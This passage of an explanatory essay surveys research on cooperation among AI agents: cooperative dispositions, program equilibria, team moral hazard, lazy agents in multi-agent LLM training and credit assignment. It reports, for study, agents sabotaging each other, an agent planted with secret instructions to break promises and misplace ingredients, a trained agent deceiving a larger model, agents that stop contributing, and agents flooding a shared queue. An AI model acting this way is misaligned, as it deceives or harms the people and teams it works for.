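These results are a reason not to rely on job titles. Calling one agent an artist and another a programmer doesn't make either better at its job if both are copies of the same model, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between their changes. But the results are weak evidence against roles in general. Anthropic says that the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction, so even a well-organised group might have produced a bad game. The agents also all had the same task, whereas in another experiment Anthropic gave agents incompatible goals and they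 sabotaged each other's work. A fairer test of roles would use agents with different abilities, on a task that at least some groups could do well.

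## The fourth view: build agents that are disposed to cooperate

Contracts, roles and social laws cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Suppose two purchasing programs with different owners meet once, on a marketplace that keeps no records and enforces no contracts. No designer controls that meeting, so whether the programs cooperate depends on their own dispositions.

Enforcement can also use up more value than it adds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff is 4 if both agents cooperate and 2 if both defect, so a mechanism that uses more than 2 points per encounter leaves the group worse off than if both had defected. A disposition to cooperate takes little to maintain once an agent has it, and the agent carries it into new settings.

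AI agents may need good dispositions more than people do. Anthropic notes that these agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Its models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own incentives, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

It is harder to say which disposition the agents should have. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, argue that training models to be naively prosocial is often insufficient, because an agent acts for a particular person or firm. An agent with access to someone's savings shouldn't give them away without permission, and an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it could get a better deal.

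### Concern for others

The simplest cooperative disposition is to care about other agents' payoffs. As noted earlier, an agent that adds $w$ times its partner's payoff to its own cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if $w$ is above 1/2. The same threshold applies in the three-player public goods game if the agent gives weight $w$ to each of the other players' payoffs. Contributing lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the other two by 0.5, so it contributes if $0.5w + 0.5w > 0.5$. An agent can therefore care almost twice as much about itself as about any other agent and still cooperate.

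Larger groups require a slightly higher weight. With $n$ agents and a multiplier of $m$, a contributor loses $1 - m/n$ and each of the others gains $m/n$, so the condition becomes

$$w \ge \frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}.$$

With thirty agents and a multiplier of 1.5, this is about 0.66. It never exceeds 2/3, however large the group.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same thing differently, by adding a multiple α of the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which one of the group's best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total by 1, so the level is 1. In the public goods game, a free-rider gains 0.5 and lowers the total by 0.5, so the level is again 1. The group's total includes the agent's own payoff, so an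 α of 1 counts that payoff twice and everyone else's once, which is equivalent to a weight of 1/2. In general, $w = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

Apt and Schäfer find that some games have an infinite selfishness level, including a version of the tragedy of the commons. Suppose each of ten fishing crews chooses an effort and earns that effort multiplied by one minus the total effort. The group earns the most when total effort is 1/2. Near that point, a crew that fishes slightly more gains noticeably while the group loses almost nothing, so some incentive to overfish remains at every finite α.

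Even where concern for others can't produce the best outcome exactly, it can come close. Selfish crews earn only 33% of the highest possible total, whereas crews with a weight of 1/2 earn 92%.

A more serious problem is that this kind of agent also cooperates with defectors. Cooperating still lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it gets 0 while a selfish partner gets 3. Selfish agents can exploit it, which is a reason to look for dispositions that depend on who the partner is.

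### Reasoning from similarity

An entirely selfish agent might cooperate if it expects its partner to make the same choice. Suppose that this happens with probability $p$. If the agent cooperates, it expects $2p$. If it defects, it gets 1 when its partner also defects and 3 when its partner cooperates, so it expects $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$2p \ge 3 - 2p, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

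The disputed step is treating one's own choice as a guide to what the partner will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's version of the argument, in which he compared the agents to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

The step is valid under evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, but not under causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects count. The agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's choice, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. This supports cooperation between two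 copies of the same program, but a statistical correlation between the agents' choices isn't enough.

This is mostly a philosophical puzzle for people, because no two people think that much alike, but copies of a language model might. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same software project at the same time, 18 of them gave a new branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Similarity signals among language models

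Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models act on this reasoning. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

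| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

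Many of the models that switched did so below 75% because they treated the score as the probability $s$ that the partner would copy their choice. They usually assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Cooperating then yields $2s$ and defecting yields 1, so the threshold is 1/2. The two thresholds agree if a partner that isn't copying tosses a fair coin. Half of its independent choices then match by chance, so a copying probability of 1/2 gives a matching probability of 3/4.

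The models also responded sensibly when the payoffs changed. Kundu and colleagues increased what a cooperator gives its partner from 2 to either 5 or 9, which lowers the copying threshold to about 20% or 10%, respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly every time once scores reached 10% to 30%. The models' written reasoning usually mentioned their own payoff and rarely the group's total, so their cooperation doesn't look like altruism.

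However, the score influenced the models even when it was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the difference between the agents instead of their similarity, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

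Cooperation was also much rarer in the three-player public goods game. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time and Claude never did, although Gemini often contributed from a score of 60%. But the calculated threshold for contributing is still 1/2, because if each of the other two players copies the agent with probability $s$, contributing loses the agent 0.5 and gains it $0.5s$ from each of them.

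Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on moral questions or personality tests recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, recovered only 2%, because the models' answers differed too much. But when the models read one another's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they recovered 62%, apparently because they rated themselves as much more alike than their answers suggested.

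Anthropic observed the opposite result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. This is compatible with the calculation above, because similarity makes agents' choices match whether they cooperate or defect. Two copies that both reason "defection is dominant" get 1 each. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned this way when told that the similarity was 100%.

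A designer who relies on similarity therefore needs agents that are alike and that treat their own choice as evidence. Agents that meet the second condition may become more common. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents don't need to guess how alike they are if they can inspect each other. In a program game, each owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program and then chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no owner can gain by replacing only their own program.

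One program that supports cooperation compares its own code with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 2. If one owner submits a different program instead, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. This reasoning doesn't require a disputed decision theory, because an owner's choice of program affects what the other program does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

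This program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would defect against a copy of itself with a single comment added to the code. Barasz and colleagues propose a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so they would never finish if they tried to simulate each other. They can escape this loop because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can also prove the statement.

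If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The formal system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The argument works even if the two are written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues say that a version of the theorem still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough.

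Another solution is to let programs simulate each other with a small chance of stopping at each step. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that, without a shared source of random numbers, such programs can't support every outcome that other program equilibria can.

FairBot never cooperates with an agent that defects on it, so Barasz and colleagues call it unexploitable. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which they consider a waste. Their preferred program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects on the unconditional cooperator and gets a payoff of 3. An unexploitable agent can therefore still exploit others, so a designer who wants agents that neither exploit nor are exploited should prefer FairBot.

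Reading code also makes many other outcomes possible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that a single round can sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational, meaning that each agent gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent might always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, which gives them 4/3 and 7/3. The first agent still does better than the 1 it would get if its partner's program punished it for refusing.

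Language models can already read simple programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. They also had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play repeated games, and each agent could see its opponent's previous program. Agents told to use deception did not substantially outscore their opponents.

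Most AI agents, however, are huge neural networks rather than short programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that an agent would have to process another network at least as large as itself, and proposes showing each agent a single number instead. The number measures how different the two agents' policies are, and each agent cooperates if the number is below a threshold its owner chose.

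Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting on a cooperator pays 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. An owner who lowers its threshold to 0.9 makes its agent defect 20% of the time, which gains 0.2. But the gap of 0.1 makes the partner defect 10% of the time, which costs 0.3. (With the original payoffs, the gain and the loss cancel exactly.)

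Learning these policies is harder. When networks started from random settings and took turns learning to respond to each other, they usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

### Agents that anticipate how others learn

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent treats everyone else as a fixed part of its environment. It learns that defecting earns more reward against its current partner, but not that its defections teach the partner to defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models this way on three repeated games. All of them ended up playing greedily, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

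Learning-aware agents account for their effect on the partner's learning. An early method called LOLA does this by modelling the partner's next update, much as Baumann's planning agent does from outside the game. Small networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

Piche and colleagues use a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens each of an agent's actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

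$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum is positive if the agent has done well recently, and training then strengthens actions that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and training weakens those actions. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. It needs the partner's advantages only during training.

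Baumann proposes a related approach called gradual tit-for-tat, in which an agent estimates how cooperative its partner is and cooperates to roughly the same degree. This would be useful where full cooperation is hard to achieve but partial cooperation is much better than none.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on a game in which two agents repeatedly divide coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other, and neither knows which it is until they talk. They earn the most together by being honest and giving all the coins to the agent that values them more. The "selfish" agents in the table were trained to maximize their own reward, the "generous" ones to maximize the sum of both rewards, and the "reciprocal" ones with Advantage Alignment. All were fine-tuned from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B.

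| Pair | Average reward per round |
| --- | --- |
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 each |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 each |
| Generous and selfish | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 each |
| Reciprocal and selfish | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and generous | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Fine-tuning agents on the sum of rewards produces almost perfect cooperation when all of them are trained this way, but these generous agents do terribly with selfish partners. Reciprocal agents give up some of the gains from cooperation in exchange for protection against exploitation. They also exploit generous partners, though much less than selfish agents do.

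The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. They also tested only two agents at a time.

Prompting takes fewer resources than training but is less effective. Piche and colleagues instructed untrained models to play strategies like tit-for-tat, which worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games. One likely reason is that in the prisoner's dilemma an agent only has to copy its partner's last move, whereas in a negotiation it has to work out whether its partner's offer was unfair.

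A prompt can still change an agent's general approach. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave some agents a cooperative prompt, which told them to maximise their payoffs without deceiving or exploiting their opponents. The programs these agents wrote relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation and used direct imitation more than the others did.

### Whether the disposition lasts

One objection to this approach is that cooperative dispositions may not survive. Piche and colleagues produced greedy agents through ordinary training on the agents' own rewards, without trying to make them selfish. A firm that wants its agent to negotiate better might train it the same way.

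Competition could have a similar effect. Suppose a fraction $x$ of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. Cooperators earn $2x$ on average and defectors earn $3x + (1 - x) = 1 + 2x$. Defectors earn 1 more for any $x$, so if owners copy the most successful agents, the cooperators will disappear.

Conditional cooperators are harder to displace. If they can recognise one another and defect against everyone else, they earn $2x + (1 - x) = 1 + x$, while defectors earn 1. Even a few conditional cooperators therefore earn more than the defectors around them.

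Training experiments also provide some evidence. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, set to reason only briefly. The agent learned to exploit the larger model, which sometimes accepted its claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. When they trained selfish agents against fixed reciprocal agents instead, the selfish agents learned to cooperate, because that was the best way to earn rewards. Because the reciprocal agents were fixed, we can't tell from this test whether they would remain reciprocal if their owners kept training them for profit.

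How well conditional cooperators do also depends on how well they recognise defectors. If they mistake a fraction $e$ of defectors for their own kind, they earn more than defectors only if their share of the population, $x$, is above $e/(1-e)$. With an error rate of 12%, that threshold is about 14%. If they can't inspect each other and rely on repeated meetings instead, the threshold is 25% in the earlier example with δ = 0.8.

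Once the defectors are gone, conditional and unconditional cooperators earn the same. Owners can then switch to unconditional cooperators, which are simpler to build, and if enough do, defectors can return. PrudentBot would prevent this by exploiting any unconditional cooperators it met.

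## Does a shared goal prevent negligence?

Agents that share a goal can still neglect their work. Economists who study teams have shown how people who all want more output can still produce too little of it, and machine learning researchers have found that agents can stop contributing even when they have nothing to gain by it. The first view, however, depends on the idea that agents with a shared goal have no reason to withhold effort, and designers of systems with a single owner often assume this. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, points out that the contract net relies on the same assumption: because the agents have a common goal, nobody needs to motivate a winning bidder to do its best.

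Much of the disagreement is about what the agents share. They may want the same outcome while each weighs only its own effort against it, which leaves room for negligence. If they share a whole utility function, which subtracts everyone's effort, no agent gains by shirking, but an agent may still fail to learn what it should do.

### The team problem

Moral hazard is the economists' term for a situation in which an agent chooses how much effort or care to take, others can't observe the choice, and they bear part of the loss if it takes too little. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied what happens when this applies to every member of a group. In a simple version of his problem, the output of $n$ agents is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of $e$ costs the agent $e^2/2$. Everyone can see the total output but not who produced it. If they split it equally, agent $i$ receives

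$$u_i = \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_n}{n} - \frac{e_i^2}{2}.$$

A small increase in effort adds the same amount to output, and costs the agent $e$ times that amount. The group therefore does best if each agent raises its effort to 1. But an agent gets only $1/n$ of what it adds, so it stops at $1/n$. For three agents, the results are:

| | Effort per agent | Output | Total cost of effort | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
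| Efficient effort | 1 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Equal split | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Each agent gets about 0.28 when it could have had 0.5. Larger teams do worse. Ten agents would each choose an effort of 0.1, so together they would produce no more than one agent working for itself would.

Changing the shares doesn't solve this. Suppose all three agents work fully, and one cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9. It saves 0.095, and output falls from 3 to 2.9. Since nobody knows who slacked, a rule that deters all three must cut everyone's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.285 in total. But the agents divide the whole output, so their total pay falls by only 0.1, and at least one of them gains by slacking. Border (2004) proves in *Moral hazard in teams* that, in general, no rule for dividing the whole output makes efficient effort an equilibrium, even if pay jumps at certain thresholds.

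### Group bonuses

The team can restore full effort by leaving output undivided when it falls short of a target. Suppose each agent gets 1 if output reaches 3, and nothing otherwise. If two agents each put in 1, the third gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. Full effort is now an equilibrium, in which the agents receive everything they produce.

But the threat has to be credible. If one agent does nothing and the others work fully, output is 2, and all three would rather share it than lose it. If the agents expect to share it, the shirker gets 2/3 for no effort, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by working. Holmstrom concludes that teams benefit from an outsider who administers a scheme that doesn't pay out the whole output, and he suggests that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships.

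An owner who keeps the forfeited output creates a different problem, because it gains when the team fails. It earns nothing if this team succeeds and 2 if one agent does nothing, so it could secretly pay an agent 0.6 to shirk. Software agents with a single owner avoid both problems, because the owner can withhold a reward inside a program without throwing away any of the product.

The bonus also leaves an equilibrium in which nobody works. If two agents do nothing, the third would need an effort of 3, at a cost of 4.5, to earn a bonus of 1, so it does nothing either. Each agent then gets 0, which is worse than the equal split. In other equilibria, the group reaches the target even though one agent neglects its share. For example, two agents can put in 1.4 each while the third puts in 0.2. Each of the two hard workers has an effort cost of 0.98 and earns 1, so neither gains by stopping.

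These bad equilibria disappear if each agent receives the whole output minus 2. Each then gains the full value of what it adds, as it would with a difference utility, so an effort of 1 is a dominant strategy. When output is 3, each agent gets 1, as before. But if output is 0, each owes 2, which an agent without money can't pay.

Monitoring is another way to rule out universal shirking. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) consider a manager who can divide the agents into groups and get a signal of how well each group performed. If the manager wants everyone working to be the only equilibrium, it should use all the monitoring it has and make the groups equally large. This is not always true if the manager accepts other equilibria as well.

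A team whose members dislike risk may not need an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one agent after a poor result. The fines can go to the agent that escapes, so the team doesn't have to destroy anything. If the agents can't predict who will escape, the risk of a fine deters them more than a certain fine of the same average size would. Rasmusen also shows that Holmstrom's solution doesn't always produce efficient effort when agents are risk-averse.

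### Lazy agents without selfish motives

Now suppose each agent's utility is the group's output minus everyone's effort costs. Each agent's best effort is then 1, whatever the others do and without any bonus. The goal has to include the costs because, if only output counted, the agents would keep adding effort without limit, which for software means an enormous computing bill. The first view is therefore right about incentives, but the agents may not find out which of their actions help.

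In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues named this the "lazy agent" problem. They give the example of two football players who learn by trial and error, with the team's goals as their only reward. Suppose one scores from 30% of its shots and the other from 10%. When the weaker player shoots instead of the stronger one, the team scores less on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it the better scorer.

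In one experiment, a single learning program controlled both players, and one player still became inactive. This is not free-riding in the economic sense, because there was no second party to benefit from the player's idleness.

Their remedy was to train a network to split the team's expected future reward into separate values for each agent:

$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and $a_i$ is its action. The network learns these parts from the team reward alone. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part, which also maximises the sum. In a range of two-player maze games, this worked much better than training one central program or letting each agent learn separately from the team reward. It worked best when the agents also shared network weights, knew their roles and had channels for exchanging information.

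However, a sum of separate values can't represent a game in which the value of one agent's effort depends on the other's, so the network can only approximate it. The stag hunt is such a game. Its totals could be split into separate values only if those for the two matching outcomes (4 and 2) added up to the same number as those for the two mismatched ones (1 and 1), but the sums are 6 and 2.

### The problem returns in reasoning models

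Lazy agents reappeared when researchers began training teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied an existing method in which one agent plans a solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Both get the same reward, which depends on the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written.

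Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's access to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next one changed. Both agents had a substantial influence before training, but the second agent's fell almost to zero as training went on. Both agents ran on the same network with different instructions, so here too neither agent selfishly benefited from the laziness.

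The researchers traced part of the cause to a detail of the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose the agents reach a correct answer in two turns on one attempt and four on another. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the short one more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were shorter, so the formula favored them.

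Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalises short conversations less when the answer is wrong. This seems to be a mistake, since dividing by a smaller number makes each turn's penalty larger. The formula should favour short successes and long failures, so it can't fully explain the laziness. When they tested removing the division, they found that it helped but didn't solve the problem.

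Telling the agents not to give trivial replies restored only part of the influence the second agent had lost in training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it and 75.6% with the instruction. These differences are only three to six problems, so the measurements of influence are better evidence than the scores.

The full remedy removes the division and adds two rewards. One is for messages that influence the next step, averaged over messages with similar content so that the wording matters less. The second agent earns the other if it discards its earlier work and doing so makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems for two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

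| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, after training | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Team without training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Team trained on the shared reward | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Team trained with the full remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The team with a shared reward did worse than a single agent, but with the remedy it did better. When Zhang and colleagues left out the reward for influence, accuracy dropped on all four problem sets they checked. But influence is an imperfect measure of effort, because a misleading message also changes what comes next. The reward for a correct final answer limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

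### Giving each agent its own credit

A more direct solution is to give each agent a difference utility, which rewards it only for what the team would lose without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "Thinker", which writes out reasoning, and a "Solver", which gives the answer. They had the Solver also answer without help, and credited the Thinker with the difference in reward. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets nothing. The same method doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there is no answer. Its reward instead combined the results of the two attempts.

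With one training algorithm, this credit gave higher accuracy on MATH500 than a shared reward for all four models tested. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the same model fell from 57.5% to 45%, while the other three improved. With a different algorithm, the credit lowered Olmo 3's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also needs extra attempts at each problem, so the comparison with a shared reward isn't equal.

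*COSAC* (2026) tested individual credit in a team of four very small models that answered science questions in turn. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the team reached a final reward of 0.91 with individual credit and 0.84 with a standard method. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, the standard method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The test used only ten questions, so it shows that the method can work but provides little evidence about larger teams.

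Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time can also miss useful work. Suppose two agents both check a program, and either would find its one flaw. Removing either changes nothing, so neither gets credit, and both may learn to stop checking. A Shapley value avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Each checker joins before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls a method based on Shapley values the most principled of those it covers, and says that another method, which gives every agent the team reward, doesn't directly address free-riding. One drawback of Shapley values is that they reward both agents for checking even if one check is enough.

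*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), also a survey, describes a method in which another language model reads the whole conversation and assesses what each agent contributed. This is flexible, but an agent trained on such assessments has a reason to look useful to the judge. Li and colleagues tried a cautious version, with mixed results. Their agents rated themselves and each other, but the ratings could change their rewards only slightly.

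A designer should also check whether an unproductive agent is lazy or merely redundant. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debates among language models with studies of human groups, using a formula in which each member of a group of $N$ is $N^{t-1}$ times as productive as it would be alone. Estimates of $t$ were between 0.49 and 0.90 for people and at most 0.13 for the models. By that formula, eight people do the work of 2.8 to 6.5 people working alone, whereas eight models do the work of at most 1.3 models. The models' answers were highly correlated, so an extra model added little even if it worked as hard as the others, and the paper explicitly doesn't attribute the result to loafing.

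*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) claims to find "cognitive loafing" in language models. However, its tests involved no live exchanges between agents, and the behavior it describes is mostly deference to peers. An agent may work hard on a question and still defer to a wrong majority, so these results are weak evidence of withheld effort.

### Contracts for effort nobody can see

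A manager who hires somebody else's agent can't use any of these training methods. The manager has to make effort worthwhile through payment, usually without seeing the effort. Kraus adapts solutions from economics to this problem, using examples of rubbish-collecting robots that belong to two companies.

If the result depends only on effort, the manager can pay only for the result it wants. This is harder when the result also depends on luck. In one of Kraus's examples, a robot collects rubbish worth either 8 or 10. Low effort costs the robot 1 and gives a 1/4 chance of the better result, while high effort costs it 2 and gives a 7/8 chance. The robot can instead stay at home and get 1.

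The robot's expected payment after costs must be at least 1, which is the participation condition, and high effort must leave it with at least as much as low effort. In Kraus's solution, the manager keeps a fixed 6.75 and the robot gets the rest, which is 1.25 after a poor result and 3.25 after a good one. High effort then gives the robot an expected payment of 3, or 1 after costs. Low effort gives it 1.75, or 0.75 after costs, so the robot chooses high effort without supervision.

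This contract works because the robot receives the full value of its extra effort. A team can't promise that to every member unless an outsider covers the difference, so hidden effort is a harder problem in a group than with a single contractor.

Monitoring the robot with a camera would add nothing here. High effort yields 9.75 on average. Compensating the robot for its effort and matching what it would get at home leaves 6.75, all of which the manager already receives. Kraus reports more generally that, under the conditions of this kind of example, monitoring brings no gain if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

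Monitoring can help if the contractor robot dislikes risk, because such a robot demands extra pay for a contract under which bad luck costs it money. If the manager can observe effort, even imprecisely, it may be able to save some of that extra pay by offering a steadier wage and reducing it only when the robot seems to have slacked. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the cost of the monitoring and of any mistaken accusations.

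Vigilance has other drawbacks when agents have to monitor each other. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents make soup in a simulated kitchen. In most of the 720 three-minute sessions, one agent had secret instructions to cause trouble in one of several ways, such as promising to do a job and then doing something else, or leaving ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

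The other agents usually identified the culprit, but this wasn't enough for the team to recover. It helped if the message naming the culprit also described what had gone wrong, because the others could then work around the problem. When the culprit was the agent that broke its promises, teammates made almost half of their corrections by changing their own plans instead of giving it orders.

Heo and colleagues also told some teams to work out who was causing any breakdown and confront that agent. The instruction helped against the culprit that misplaced ingredients, the most damaging type, but it cut soup production by 37.5% in teams without a culprit. Agents looking for shirkers have less time to cook. The experiment can't show how often agents neglect their work unprompted, since Heo and colleagues planted the bad behaviour.

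### A flooded queue and unused facts

Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 show how groups of current models can fail when nobody has set up an agent to misbehave. In one, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

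These agents neglected the shared system by overloading it, which is closer to overfishing than to skipping work. Anthropic attributes the failure to similar agents acting alike and doesn't say that they shared a goal, so the result isn't a counterexample to the first view. If each agent cared only about its own jobs, making requests more often was a sensible way to get ahead of the others. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum to agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

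The other experiment is more relevant to the dispute because the agents had a common task. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic compares this to findings that people in groups often don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

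Shirking doesn't explain this well, because mentioning a fact takes an agent almost no effort and Anthropic describes no conflict of interest. The agents probably failed to realise how important their own facts were, or gave too little weight to a lone dissenter. A bonus for the right decision wouldn't fix either error directly. A designer might do better to have every agent list its facts before any of them states a preference.

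Payment matters more if sharing information takes effort or gives away an advantage. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that in many situations a contract based on ranking can lead team members to share what they know and work efficiently. A ranking provides some information about individuals, so the contract can take pay from one member and give it to another, and the team doesn't have to destroy output.

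### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would vary only how computing costs are charged to the agents. Suppose a team of current agents maintains a large program for several weeks. In one version, each agent's reward is the value of the team's work minus everyone's computing costs. In the other, each agent's reward is an equal share of that value minus its own computing costs. If the agents check less carefully in the second version, private costs are causing the neglect, and better contracts should reduce it. If they are equally careless in both, the designer should look at how they learn and communicate.

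Language models free-ride in one-off public goods games when told to maximise their own points, but a team may behave differently after months of training on a reward. Tests that rely on instructions alone might miss this difference, so researchers would have to test the agents both before and after such training.

They would also need to find out what each agent adds by removing agents one at a time and comparing the team with a single agent that has the same computing budget. Planting flaws that only one agent can see would help distinguish an agent that didn't look from one that found the flaw but didn't report it.

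The evidence leaves most of this question open. The experiments on individual credit used small models in teams of two or four, on questions whose answers a program can check. Deployed teams often work on tasks with no such check, where careless work may look the same as careful work for months.

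## Does rationality protect an agent from exploitation?

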